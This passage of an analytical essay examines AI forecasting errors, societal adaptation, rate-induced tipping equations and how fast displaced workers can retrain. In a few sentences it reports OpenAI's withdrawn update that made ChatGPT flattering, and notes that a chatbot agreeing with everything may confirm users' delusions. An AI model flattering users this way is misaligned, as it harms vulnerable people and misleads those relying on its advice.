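The four misses in the same direction are probably closer to one miss than four, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who got that wrong in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, was likely to get all four wrong.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture sixty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. A government preparing for the next year or two could have done as well as an individual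 forecaster by extending the trend itself.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes the revisions to its forecasts. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, although their median dates were later. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates "haven't changed much" and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

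Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

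A miss that large suggests the model was wrong about something important, and its developers say so. But they were reacting to an estimate, and METR itself would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The group's earlier errors went the other way. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, a figure the group later raised to about 75%. Since the errors go in both directions, a reader can't correct the next forecast by adding or subtracting a few years.

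Small assumptions can also move the dates a long way. One parameter in the group's model controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that this parameter alone could shift the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. A ministry deciding how many programmers to train would need to know which date to plan for, but a hospital that only wants to know whether next year's models will be better at reading scans can probably just extend the trend.

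### Use and social effect

Forecasts of how much people will use AI have a mixed record. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to gain many users in 2025, and they did. It also predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. A professional forecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because capabilities build up while regulation and other obstacles slow their release into everyday use. This fits survey evidence that most workers use AI for only a small part of their jobs.

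But it is hard to tell from total revenue what people are paying for. In its account of the flattering update, OpenAI wrote that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. The company could read its own usage data and still underestimated what this change meant for safety.

Social effects have been the hardest to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call the predictions about technology in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* eerily accurate. But overall, the essay's predictions about society did not even get the direction right, as Kokotajlo has conceded.

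AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants, took most observers by surprise. They can harm users' mental health, and flattery makes this danger worse, because a chatbot that agrees with everything may confirm a delusion that a friend would question. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they and others had warned that chatbots could be addictive or bad for mental health, mostly by analogy with social media. But these warnings were too general for a developer or a doctor to learn from them what would go wrong or how to prevent it.

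Many people made the opposite mistake about election manipulation, expecting harm soon that, in Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement, has not materialized. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they reviewed AI-made content from that year's elections. Half of it had no deceptive purpose, and most of the rest could have been made cheaply without AI. This is good evidence about the fakes that people found and recorded, but weaker evidence about private conversations with chatbots, which leave no public trace. The warnings may also have made people more careful.

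### Why persuasive ability does not settle the effect

A chatbot's skill at persuasion is only one part of what decides a campaign's effect, whether or not AI can outperform trained people. The fear about elections rested on the plausible inference that if AI becomes very good at persuasion, whoever controls it can change what the public thinks. The first half of that inference has experimental support, as Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as content that people wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

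A chatbot's effect on voters also depends on whether they pay attention. People who take part in an experiment have agreed to read what the researchers give them, but a campaign can't count on that. Somebody who agrees to discuss a policy has to think about the arguments, while somebody who wants help with a recipe may barely notice a remark about taxes. Even a campaign with an extremely persuasive chatbot therefore still has to get undecided voters to talk about politics, which election forecasters would have missed if they had looked only at the quality of the arguments.

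That obstacle may not last. People may one day ask chatbots for political advice as readily as they now ask for personal advice, and they would then give the arguments their full attention. Forecasting the effect would require predicting whether people will form this habit, and measuring the model better would not help much with that.

### Whether adaptation needs foresight

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if social effects are so hard to predict, perhaps societies shouldn't rely on predicting them. Instead of "the false comfort of prediction", they want institutions that can react quickly to unforeseen effects, an approach they call resilience. On this view, premise 2 could be true and still give little support to the claim about pace.

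Collingridge had similarly advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be discovered quickly and cheaply and their effects undone at little cost. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. A school system that followed this advice might try an AI tutor in a few schools and keep its old textbooks. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers quote the dilemma and neglect his remedies.

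Croy objects that correction also needs some foresight. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to buy without some idea of what might go wrong and how badly. In 1908 no city would have paid to monitor the air for exhaust fumes, and in 2021 few health services would have had a reason to ask patients whether they confided in a chatbot. Croy's more modest proposal is that when people know little about a new technology, they should develop several versions and make sure some are easy to correct.

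AI might supply some of the missing foresight. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, too small a margin to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers them close. Nobody yet knows how much better language models can get. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* raises the possibility that the best people are already near the limit of how well anyone can predict world events.

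These contests reward good answers to questions that somebody has already written. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), collective forecasts on about a million resolved questions generally matched how often events occurred, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. But when Mouynes (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, only 16% had named the event that went on to move markets. Forecasters can do well on every question they are asked and still miss the important event because nobody asked about it. The AI Digest survey had questions about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, but none about people falling in love with chatbots. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts about AI companionship in *The Longitudinal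 Expert AI Panel*, but only after it had been in the news for months. The median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day by 2030.

The remaining option is to detect harms after release and correct them. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because users complained immediately and the company controlled every copy. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't recall downloaded copies. And if a harm builds up slowly, there may be no complaint to react to. Wiener compared this lack of feedback to ataxia, in which a patient can't stand, even if his muscles are sound, because he can't sense his body's position.

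Measuring a slow harm takes time, however fast the technology changes. Between October and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new versions of their leading models. Researchers who want to know how a year of using an AI companion affects a teenager will be studying a product that changes several times before they finish. They need to get the answer while it still applies to something people use, but they don't need to predict it. Slower releases would help with that even if nobody's forecasts improved.

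## When the speed of change does the harm

Slower releases help only if people use the extra time to adjust. Premise 3 is that societies adjust at limited speeds. Few would dispute this, because rewriting procedures and retraining workforces take time. It is less obvious why adjusting late would do lasting damage, when a society could catch up afterwards.

### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI at a given level of capability and diffusion. A company that delays a model or trains it to refuse dangerous requests is therefore not an example of adaptation, because it changes the capability or its diffusion. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

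"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" traces harm through five steps. Somebody develops a capability, it becomes available to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, the use causes an initial harm, and that leads to further damage. Adaptation acts on the last three steps by avoiding the harmful use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the further damage.

The running example is spear phishing, the use of deceptive messages written for one particular person. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write such messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The company and the state can respond in several ways without changing the model. To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can make punishment likely enough to deter people. To defend against the messages that still arrive, the company can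 train its staff, install software that flags suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. If the criminal gets in anyway and sells the files to a foreign state, there are still remedies. The company may have planted false documents among the real ones, and the government can give engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, who may need their practical knowledge to use the plans.

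Bernardi and colleagues describe developing and carrying out such measures as a three-stage cycle: identifying and assessing a risk, finding and comparing responses, and putting the best ones into practice and measuring the results, which leads back to the first stage. The arms manufacturer's security team would have to notice that convincing messages had become easy to produce, choose between training and tighter access, introduce the new rules, and check how many employees were still being fooled. Each stage takes time, and the technology can change before the team has finished. By the time employees have learned to look for clumsy wording, for example, the messages may no longer contain any.

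Knowing what to do is often not enough. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Road safety is a more encouraging case. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on the same framework for general readers, road deaths rose with the number of vehicles until about 1970, then fell even as that number kept growing. Speed limits, safety campaigns, changing attitudes to drink-driving, seat belts and airbags all contributed.

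Total harm is a poor measure of adaptation because capability and diffusion rarely stay fixed. If criminals send three times as many phishing messages and each is half as likely to work as before, losses rise by half even though companies have adapted well.

Cars fit a mild version of premise 3, in which society adjusts late and many people suffer in the meantime, but the adjustment works. Bernardi and colleagues also raise a worse possibility, that some harms could become permanent if they go unchecked even for a while. In their example, automation disrupts the labour market so badly that the resulting unrest is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation would have been. In this version, falling too far behind makes society less able to catch up. Mathematicians have studied how this can happen in other systems.

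### Thresholds, shocks and rates

In a rate-induced transition, a system shifts to a different state because conditions change too fast for it to follow, although it could have followed the same change if it had happened slowly. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes these transitions from those caused by thresholds and those caused by random shocks.

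*Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between these with a ball lying in a valley next to a hill. The ball is the system's current state, and the valley is its normal condition. If the ball gets over the hill, it rolls away. At a threshold, the valley disappears, so the ball rolls away however slowly conditions changed. A random shock knocks the ball over the hill without changing the landscape. In a rate-induced transition, the valley and the hill keep their shape but move sideways. If they move slowly, the ball keeps rolling down into the valley and moves with it, but if they move quickly, the hill passes under the ball and leaves it on the far side.

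The valley never disappears in that last case. As *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) explains in technical terms, a stable state exists at every moment, and how fast it shifts determines whether the system stays with it.

Slowing AI progress would solve the problem only if the speed of change causes the harm. If society could not cope with machines having a particular ability, no matter when they got it, slowing down would only postpone the harm.

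Rate-induced transitions also occur outside mathematics. The University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) describes a laboratory experiment that exposed bacteria to an antibiotic, raising it to a high concentration either gradually or abruptly. Some mutations helped only at low concentrations, but bacteria that had them were more likely to gain a further mutation that protected them at high ones. Populations put straight into the high concentration could not evolve resistance in these two steps, so only single mutations could save them.

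Tidal marshes and mangroves can keep up with a slowly rising sea, but they are likely to fall behind when it rises by 4 millimetres a year and highly likely to at 7, according to a research summary by the Global Fund for Coral Reefs (2023). Saintilan, Horton and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Widespread retreat of coastal habitat is likely at warming levels above 1.5°C*, that coral reef islands are more likely to become unstable when the rate exceeds 7 millimetres a year.

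The clearest human example in Ritchie and colleagues is a near-blackout in England after a football semi-final in 1990. Grid operators had prepared for high demand when the match ended, but they had not expected extra time and penalties. They had foreseen how high demand would go, but when the match finally finished, it rose so fast that they had too little time to react.

### A model with one variable

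Ashwin and colleagues give a simple equation that shows how a limit on speed can arise:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

Here x is the state of the system, λ (lambda) is an outside condition that rises at a constant rate r, and μ (mu) is a fixed positive number. If λ is held fixed, the system has a resting point at x = −λ − √μ, the bottom of the valley. The top of the hill is at x = −λ + √μ, and beyond it x grows without limit. As λ rises, both points shift to lower values of x by the same amount, so x must keep decreasing to stay in the valley.

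What matters is how far x has fallen behind, which is easier to see with a new variable, y = x + λ. Its equation is

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

When μ is 1, the system is fully adjusted at y = −1, and the top of the hill is at y = +1. By the first equation, x falls fastest when y is 0, at speed μ. If λ rises at a rate r below μ, y settles at −√(μ − r), and x follows λ indefinitely with a constant lag. If λ rises faster than μ, y keeps growing for as long as the rise lasts.

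The lag also affects the speed of recovery. As the system begins to fall behind, x moves faster, which helps it keep up. Once y passes 0, x slows down, and once y passes +1, x moves the wrong way.

Suppose the system starts fully adjusted, at y = −1, and λ rises by 9 in total. At r = 0.9, y rises slowly towards −0.32 and returns to −1 after λ stops. At r = 1.1, y passes +1 shortly before λ stops, and the system never recovers. The total change is the same in both runs, and the second is only about a fifth faster. If λ rises by just 5 at r = 1.1, y reaches only about 0.06 by the end of the rise and then returns to −1, even though the change was above the speed limit throughout.

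Solving the equation for other speeds gives the largest total change that the system can survive:

| Speed of change (r) | Largest survivable total change |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | No limit |
| 1.01 | 29.7 |
| 1.1 | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| Instant jump | 2 |

Whether a change is too fast therefore depends on how far it goes. A system can survive a short burst well above its limit but fail under a long rise just above it, and a change of less than 2 is safe at any speed. Ritchie and colleagues find the same trade-off in a more general model, where the critical rate falls as the total change grows. If this holds for AI, one year of extraordinary progress followed by a plateau could do less damage than a decade of somewhat slower progress.

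Whether a system can keep up also depends on how far behind it starts. A system that begins at y = 0.5, already well behind, can follow indefinitely only if r is at most 0.75. If it begins at 0.8, the limit falls to 0.36. A society still dealing with one large change would be less able to keep up with the next.

This may be why slowing down helped so little in the simulations Panahi, Do and colleagues reported in *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023). They modelled ten real networks of plants and pollinators while conditions for the pollinators worsened at various speeds. For each network, they took 100,000 starting states from which every species would have survived under constant conditions, and counted how many ended in collapse. The share rose steeply as soon as the rate exceeded zero, then levelled off at between about 7% and 88%, depending on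 the network. They concluded that slowing the change may not prevent collapse unless the change practically stops. But they drew their starting states from the whole range of possible ones, including some already close to collapse. Slowing down should help more when a system starts near its normal condition.

### Why the weakest parts matter

A society's institutions depend on one another but adjust at different speeds. Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues modelled this in *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023). Each part of their network suits a particular outside condition and adapts towards the actual condition at its own rate. When the outside condition changes at a steady speed, the gap between the condition a part suits and the actual one settles at that speed divided by the part's rate of adaptation. In the model's units, a part eventually fails if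 this gap stays above 1.

Each part gets its ability to adapt from its neighbours. If they are all healthy, a part with half the average number of connections adapts at half the average rate. A neighbour in worse condition contributes less, and one that has failed contributes nothing.

In one simulated network of ten parts, the average rate of adaptation was 1 and conditions changed at a rate of 0.7. A part with an average number of connections could have kept up if its neighbours had stayed healthy. The poorly connected parts could not keep up, so they failed first. The better-connected parts then lost their support and failed too. Vasconcelos and colleagues also simulated 30 networks of 1,000 parts each. Above a critical rate of change every part failed, while just below it some networks collapsed and others survived.

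Averages can therefore mislead. A country's largest banks may have excellent defences against AI-assisted fraud, but they also rely on checks by small firms, which may have nobody whose job is to keep up. On this model, helping the small firms would also protect the large banks.

The result depends on the assumption that connections only help. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that connections can also transmit shocks, in which case well-connected parts might fail sooner. For example, banks benefit from sharing warnings with each other, but a bank that has lent money to other banks may fail if they do.

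### From the equation to a society

Applying the one-variable model to AI requires deciding what its symbols stand for. For payment fraud, λ could be how capable and widespread scam tools are, x banks' current procedures and their customers' current habits, and μ the fastest that banks and customers can change them. AI that helps banks find weaknesses would raise μ.

The shape of the equation is much harder to justify. A limited speed of adjustment does not by itself produce a transition. If a society always adjusted faster the further it fell behind, a faster change would only mean a longer lag. Ashwin and colleagues also have a linear model of this kind, which produces a transition only when they add a distance beyond which the system is lost. The stronger version of premise 3 similarly needs a reason why a society that is far behind becomes worse at catching up.

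A large lag could plausibly slow the response. The employees who could redesign a bank's fraud checks may also handle the victims' claims, so a flood of claims leaves them no time for the redesign. A queue for retraining places could have a similar effect on workers. But a large lag can also speed up the response, because people notice the damage and demand action. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* puts the peak of complaints about car safety in 1965, about five years before road deaths began to fall. The accumulated deaths seem to have helped bring about the correction, which is the opposite of what the model assumes. Both effects probably occur, and their balance may well differ between institutions.

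Vasconcelos and colleagues write that AI development outpaces governance and other kinds of adaptation "by many orders of magnitude", but they give no measurement of either speed, and the two have no obvious common unit. Comparing how often companies release models with how long legislatures take to pass laws would not establish a society's critical rate either, because that rate depends on how much adjustment each advance requires. Ten new models that need no new rules put less strain on a legislature than one that makes recorded evidence unreliable in court. Conversely, *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2023) shows that a system can fail to follow a change much slower than its own speed of recovery, if a small change in conditions moves its stable state a long way.

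Scientists could make the estimates for marshes because they had many coasts to compare, where the sea rose at different speeds, as well as the geological record. Evidence about societies is much thinner. Vasconcelos and colleagues say that for many systems, data on both the changing conditions and the outcomes are missing or cover only a few cases, and that general statistical methods for testing such models are lacking. Ritchie and colleagues describe their own results as qualitative. Their football match is good evidence that speed can be the problem in a human system, but it is one near miss on a power grid, and the physics of power grids is much better understood than the behavior of societies. Even in nature, *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) treats it as an open question whether most observed transitions are rate-induced. For AI, the model shows that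 a critical rate could exist, but gives no reason to think it is above or below the present pace.

The model also assumes that λ rises at the same speed whatever happens to x. This is reasonable for a marsh, which doesn't affect the sea level. But people develop, sell and use AI, and they can do less of each when it causes trouble. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering update within three days, and public resistance can also slow a technology.

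Even a weak response of this kind can change the outcome. Suppose λ starts out rising at a rate of 1.1, above the limit of 1, but the rate drops by 0.2 for every unit the system falls behind. The equation for y then has a resting point again, at about −0.23, where λ rises at about 0.95 and the system can follow it indefinitely. This reduction of roughly 14% is enough if it comes before the system has fallen too far behind.

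The feedback can also go the other way, with falling behind leading people to use more AI. Bernardi and colleagues describe how institutions might hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, find its work increasingly hard for people to check, and then turn to AI auditors. If λ starts at 0.9, which is safe by itself, and rises by 0.2 for every unit of lag, the resting point disappears and the system eventually fails. The objection that societies control the driver therefore holds only to the extent that they have reason to slow it. A bank with a backlog of fraud claims may restrict the payments that scammers exploit, or it may buy an AI system to process the claims.

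An abrupt reversal is also risky. Ritchie and colleagues show that some systems can fail because conditions return to their earlier level too quickly, even though a slower return would have been safe. If the bank dismissed its claims staff when it bought the AI system, it would need to hire and train new staff before switching the system off.

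## Whether workers can move as fast as tasks are automated

Work is a good place to test premise 3 because economists have modelled how quickly displaced workers can change jobs and have decades of data on earlier waves of automation and trade. The premise holds here only if a given amount of automation does more lasting damage when it arrives faster.

### A queue for retraining

The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, isolated the effect of speed. In this model, from February 2026, AI eventually automates a fixed share of all work, written ī, and only the timing varies. Adoption follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

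da/dt = κa(1 − a)

Here a is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already happened, and κ (kappa) sets its speed. Each automated task displaces one worker, so workers lose their jobs at the rate īκa(1 − a). This rate peaks at īκ/4, when half of the eventual automation has happened.

Suppose AI eventually automates 30% of work. If κ, the speed of adoption, is 0.2 a year, adoption takes about 22 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and at the peak 1.5% of the workforce lose their jobs each year. If κ is 0.8, the same total number of workers are displaced, but the 10% to 90% stretch takes five and a half years and the peak is 6% a year.

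In the model, displaced workers retrain and search until they either find work that AI can't do or leave the labour force for good. More give up when many others are also displaced, and when retrained workers have pushed down wages in the remaining jobs. Levy Yeyati ran the model with 35% of work automated. After the slower transition (κ = 0.15), 93.2% of the working-age population was still in the labour force, compared with 85.3% after the faster one (κ = 1). Wages in the jobs that AI can't do ended higher after the faster transition because fewer people were left to compete for them, so wages alone are a misleading measure of the harm.

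In the February model, each worker who stays in the queue retrains at the same rate however long it is. The November version, Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026), adds a ceiling. If U workers are in the queue, the number who move into new work each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where Z is the most that the whole system can handle in a year and ρ (rho) is the rate at which workers would finish if there were no queue. Records from a federal training programme put ρ at 1.26 a year, or about nine and a half months per worker. The reference case sets Z at 2.625% of the workforce a year, which equals peak displacement when κ is 0.3 and AI automates 35% of work. With those values, the formula gives the following:

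| Workers in the queue (share of workforce) | Finish per year (share of workforce) | Average wait if the queue stays that long |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 9.5 months |
| 1% | 1.0% | 12 months |
| 2% | 1.6% | 15 months |
| 5% | 2.4% | 25 months |
| 10% | 2.6% | 46 months |

When the queue of displaced workers grows from 5% to 10% of the workforce, the wait nearly doubles and hardly any more people get through. A worker facing a wait of almost four years may do better to retire or claim disability benefits. If automation takes 4.4 years rather than 14.6 to go from 10% to 90%, the share of displaced workers who leave the workforce permanently rises from 8% to 26%, or from about 2.5% to about 8% of the whole workforce.

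This model has a limit on speed but no tipping point. A longer queue never reduces the number of people who finish, so the system always catches up eventually, but the workers who left do not return. In the February version, permanent exit rises steeply with κ at low speeds and then flattens, so there is no speed below which the damage disappears. The model supports the mild version of premise 3, in which society adjusts late and some people never recover, but not the stronger version, in which falling behind makes society less able to catch up.

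Nobody has measured Z. The reference case assumes that about 4.5 million displaced workers a year, out of a US labour force of a little over 170 million, can move successfully by all routes combined. The federal programme trained only 37,119 laid-off workers in its 2024 programme year, but most people who lose a job find another without it, so its size is a poor guide to how many workers could move.

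### What faster adoption would have to deliver

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati therefore calculates how much AI would have to raise productivity for the faster path to be worthwhile, and finds a break-even gain of 7.2% for welfare and 12.0% for market output. These figures are the total rise in labour productivity from the start of the transition to full adoption, rather than annual growth. If full adoption would raise productivity by less than 7.2%, people are better off with the slower path, which reaches the same level later but loses fewer workers during the transition.

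The welfare figure is lower because people who stop working gain free time. In the model, that time is worth 58% of the earnings they give up, a percentage taken from an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of pay and hours.

The paper uses three existing estimates of AI's productivity gain: 1.4%, based on the hours that workers say AI saves them, and the OECD's low and high estimates of 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest exceeds the break-even gain for welfare of 7.2%, and none reaches 12.0%. The OECD published its estimates in 2024, and anyone who thinks they are now too low because AI has improved could reasonably conclude that the benefits of speed outweigh the harms. But a more capable AI would probably also automate more work. The break-even gain for welfare rises to 9.9% if AI automates 45% of work instead of 35%, and falls to 3.8% if it automates 25%.

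Retraining capacity matters about as much. Doubling it lowers the gain needed for welfare to break even from 7.2% to 3.4%. Gradual expansion helps much less. If capacity starts at the reference level and grows by 5% a year, the break-even gain is still 6.5%. Levy Yeyati had already argued in February that governments should build capacity before displacement peaks and then let adoption speed up.

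Employers have little reason to consider the queue. In the November model, each worker displaced at the peak costs the system's other users 1.29 years of average earnings, mostly by making them wait longer. A worker displaced five years later costs them 0.46 years. An employer who doesn't pay that cost may automate at the peak even if society as a whole would gain from a delay.

### The China shock and the case for a temporary tax

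*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2025) argues that a temporary tax on automation would make the economy more efficient, apart from any effect on inequality. Displaced workers take time to find new jobs and can't borrow much against their future pay, so they care far more about this year's income than about income in ten years. Firms weigh present costs against future gains at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect this. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) summarizes the problem as firms using the wrong discount factor and therefore automating too much.

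Lehr and Restrepo argue for a temporary tax because it protects the people who lose out during the transition. In their model, workers in a disrupted job keep working there at falling wages until they manage to leave, which happens at a constant rate. They chose that rate to match the automation of routine jobs and the "China shock", when Chinese imports to the United States tripled within a few years. Between 1992 and 2007, the average American worker in an industry exposed to those imports lost half a year's earnings relative to workers in other industries. Levy Yeyati cites related research showing that the hardest-hit areas lost jobs and wages for more than a decade, and that many people there left the labour force permanently.

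| | Automation of routine jobs | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who escape the disrupted jobs each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Welfare loss for affected workers, without a tax | 1–3% | 9.5–12% |
| Best temporary tax | 7.5–10% in 1985–1995 | 5–10% in 1991–2000 |
| Year the tax reaches 1%, with the quickest phase-out | 2020 | 2005 |
| Result for affected workers, with the tax | No loss, and gains of up to 1% | Loss below 9% |

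At those rates, half the workers in routine jobs would still be there after about 26 years, and half of those competing with Chinese imports would still be there after nearly 40. The training records behind the retraining model suggest that a move takes less than a year, but they cover workers who had already lost their jobs and chosen to retrain. Most workers in a declining industry instead keep jobs that pay less and less. Slow adjustment can therefore lower wages for decades without causing much unemployment.

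The workers hurt most by Chinese imports made up only 1.6% of the American workforce, so a loss of about a tenth of their welfare, though severe for them, would barely change the national average.

Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% over two years from 1990. About 3% of workers a year left the industries that had lost protection. Cutting tariffs so fast would have been justified only if 20% a year had left.

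The same paper estimates that slower technological progress would have brought no gain in the American episodes, even without a tax. A small tax stops only those uses in which a machine is barely cheaper than a worker, so the economy loses very little. Slower invention also holds back machines in jobs where they are far better than people, which is a much larger loss. If this carries over to AI, a society whose workers adjust too slowly should delay some uses of AI, but their slow adjustment is no reason to delay better models.

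Taxing adoption props up wages in declining jobs, which weakens workers' incentive to leave them, so the tax has to end sooner. Paying displaced workers directly would be better if officials could identify them, but it's hard to tell someone who lost a job to software from someone whose employer was badly run. Firms may also learn from one another's early attempts to use a technology, which is an argument for subsidising adoption.

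A tax on AI would also be harder to collect than a tariff. Customs officers can count containers, but an office may get an AI agent through an update to its existing software, without buying anything new.

### Waiting for a new generation

When experienced workers stay in their occupations, the mix of occupations changes only as young people enter the workforce and older people retire. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) uses American census data on men to compare two episodes. After 1900, electricity and the assembly line raised demand for manufacturing occupations. Employment in those occupations grew quickly within two decades, and older and younger workers contributed about equally. After 1980, computers and communications technology raised demand for occupations such as scientists, managers and instructors. Relative pay in those occupations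 rose quickly until 2000, but relative employment rose only after that, and all of the growth came from younger workers.

Adão and colleagues' explanation is skill specificity, meaning how much the skills that a new technology rewards differ from those most workers already have. Factory jobs in 1900 involved tasks fairly similar to those in other jobs, but computer-intensive jobs in 1980 did not, so experienced workers could not easily switch into them. The resulting shortage of workers drove up pay in those jobs, which attracted young people who could still choose what to learn. Adão and colleagues calculate that the welfare loss from the slow transition would have been a third smaller if older workers could have responded readily to higher pay.

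It isn't clear which past episode AI will resemble. People can give a chatbot instructions in ordinary language, so using one may not require very specific skills. But if AI takes over office work and the remaining demand is for nurses and electricians, a 50-year-old accountant will find the move as hard as a typist found moving into software.

Computer science enrolment is an early test of whether young people respond as the theory predicts. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) cites National Student Clearinghouse figures that show undergraduate enrolment in computer science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students seem to have chosen other subjects instead of skipping university.

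Young people changed course within two years, far faster than older workers left routine jobs, which fits the theory. But this is a weak test because, although press reports link the fall to AI, a general slump in technology hiring would discourage students in the same way. The students are also predicting the job market four years ahead. If AI makes programmers more valuable, they will have left the field just before a shortage.

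Even if young people respond quickly, the effect on the whole workforce is limited. If a working life lasts 40 years, about one worker in forty retires each year. In jobs that make up 30% of the workforce, those retirements amount to 0.75% of the whole workforce, so employers could cut that many jobs each year without dismissing anyone. If AI eventually automates all of these jobs, peak displacement is 1.5% of the workforce per year at κ = 0.2, twice the retirement rate, and 6% at κ = 0.8, eight times the retirement rate. The computer transition took about as long as a working life, so much of the adjustment could happen through retirement.

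### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign that AI has already affected employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll processor ADP on millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), the pattern remains after controlling for interest rates and remote work, and after excluding the technology industry.

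Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same gap in public data. They ranked industries by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and compared the most exposed fifth with the rest. They then compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. To see whether the gap had appeared before, they repeated the analysis for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths. The table converts their results for 21 states into percentages.

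| Change in employment | 2001 recession and after | 2008–09 recession and after | Recent period, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young workers, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older workers, exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older workers, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra relative loss for young workers in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

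The recent gap is about as large as the two earlier ones, which opened long before generative AI existed. Young people in exposed industries evidently suffer when employers cut back for any reason. But the recent gap, unlike the earlier ones, opened without a recession, and outside recessions the gap normally stays between about −8% and +9%. Employment of older workers in these industries also fell in both earlier episodes, whereas this time it appears to have held up.

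Evidence for the gap is weaker in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Meng and Chen found a national gap of about 12% in that survey between July 2025 and September 2026, but almost none before then. When they gave every combination of occupation and state the same weight, the gap shrank to about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. They could not rule out interest rates as a cause and concluded that the data cannot establish that AI caused the decline.

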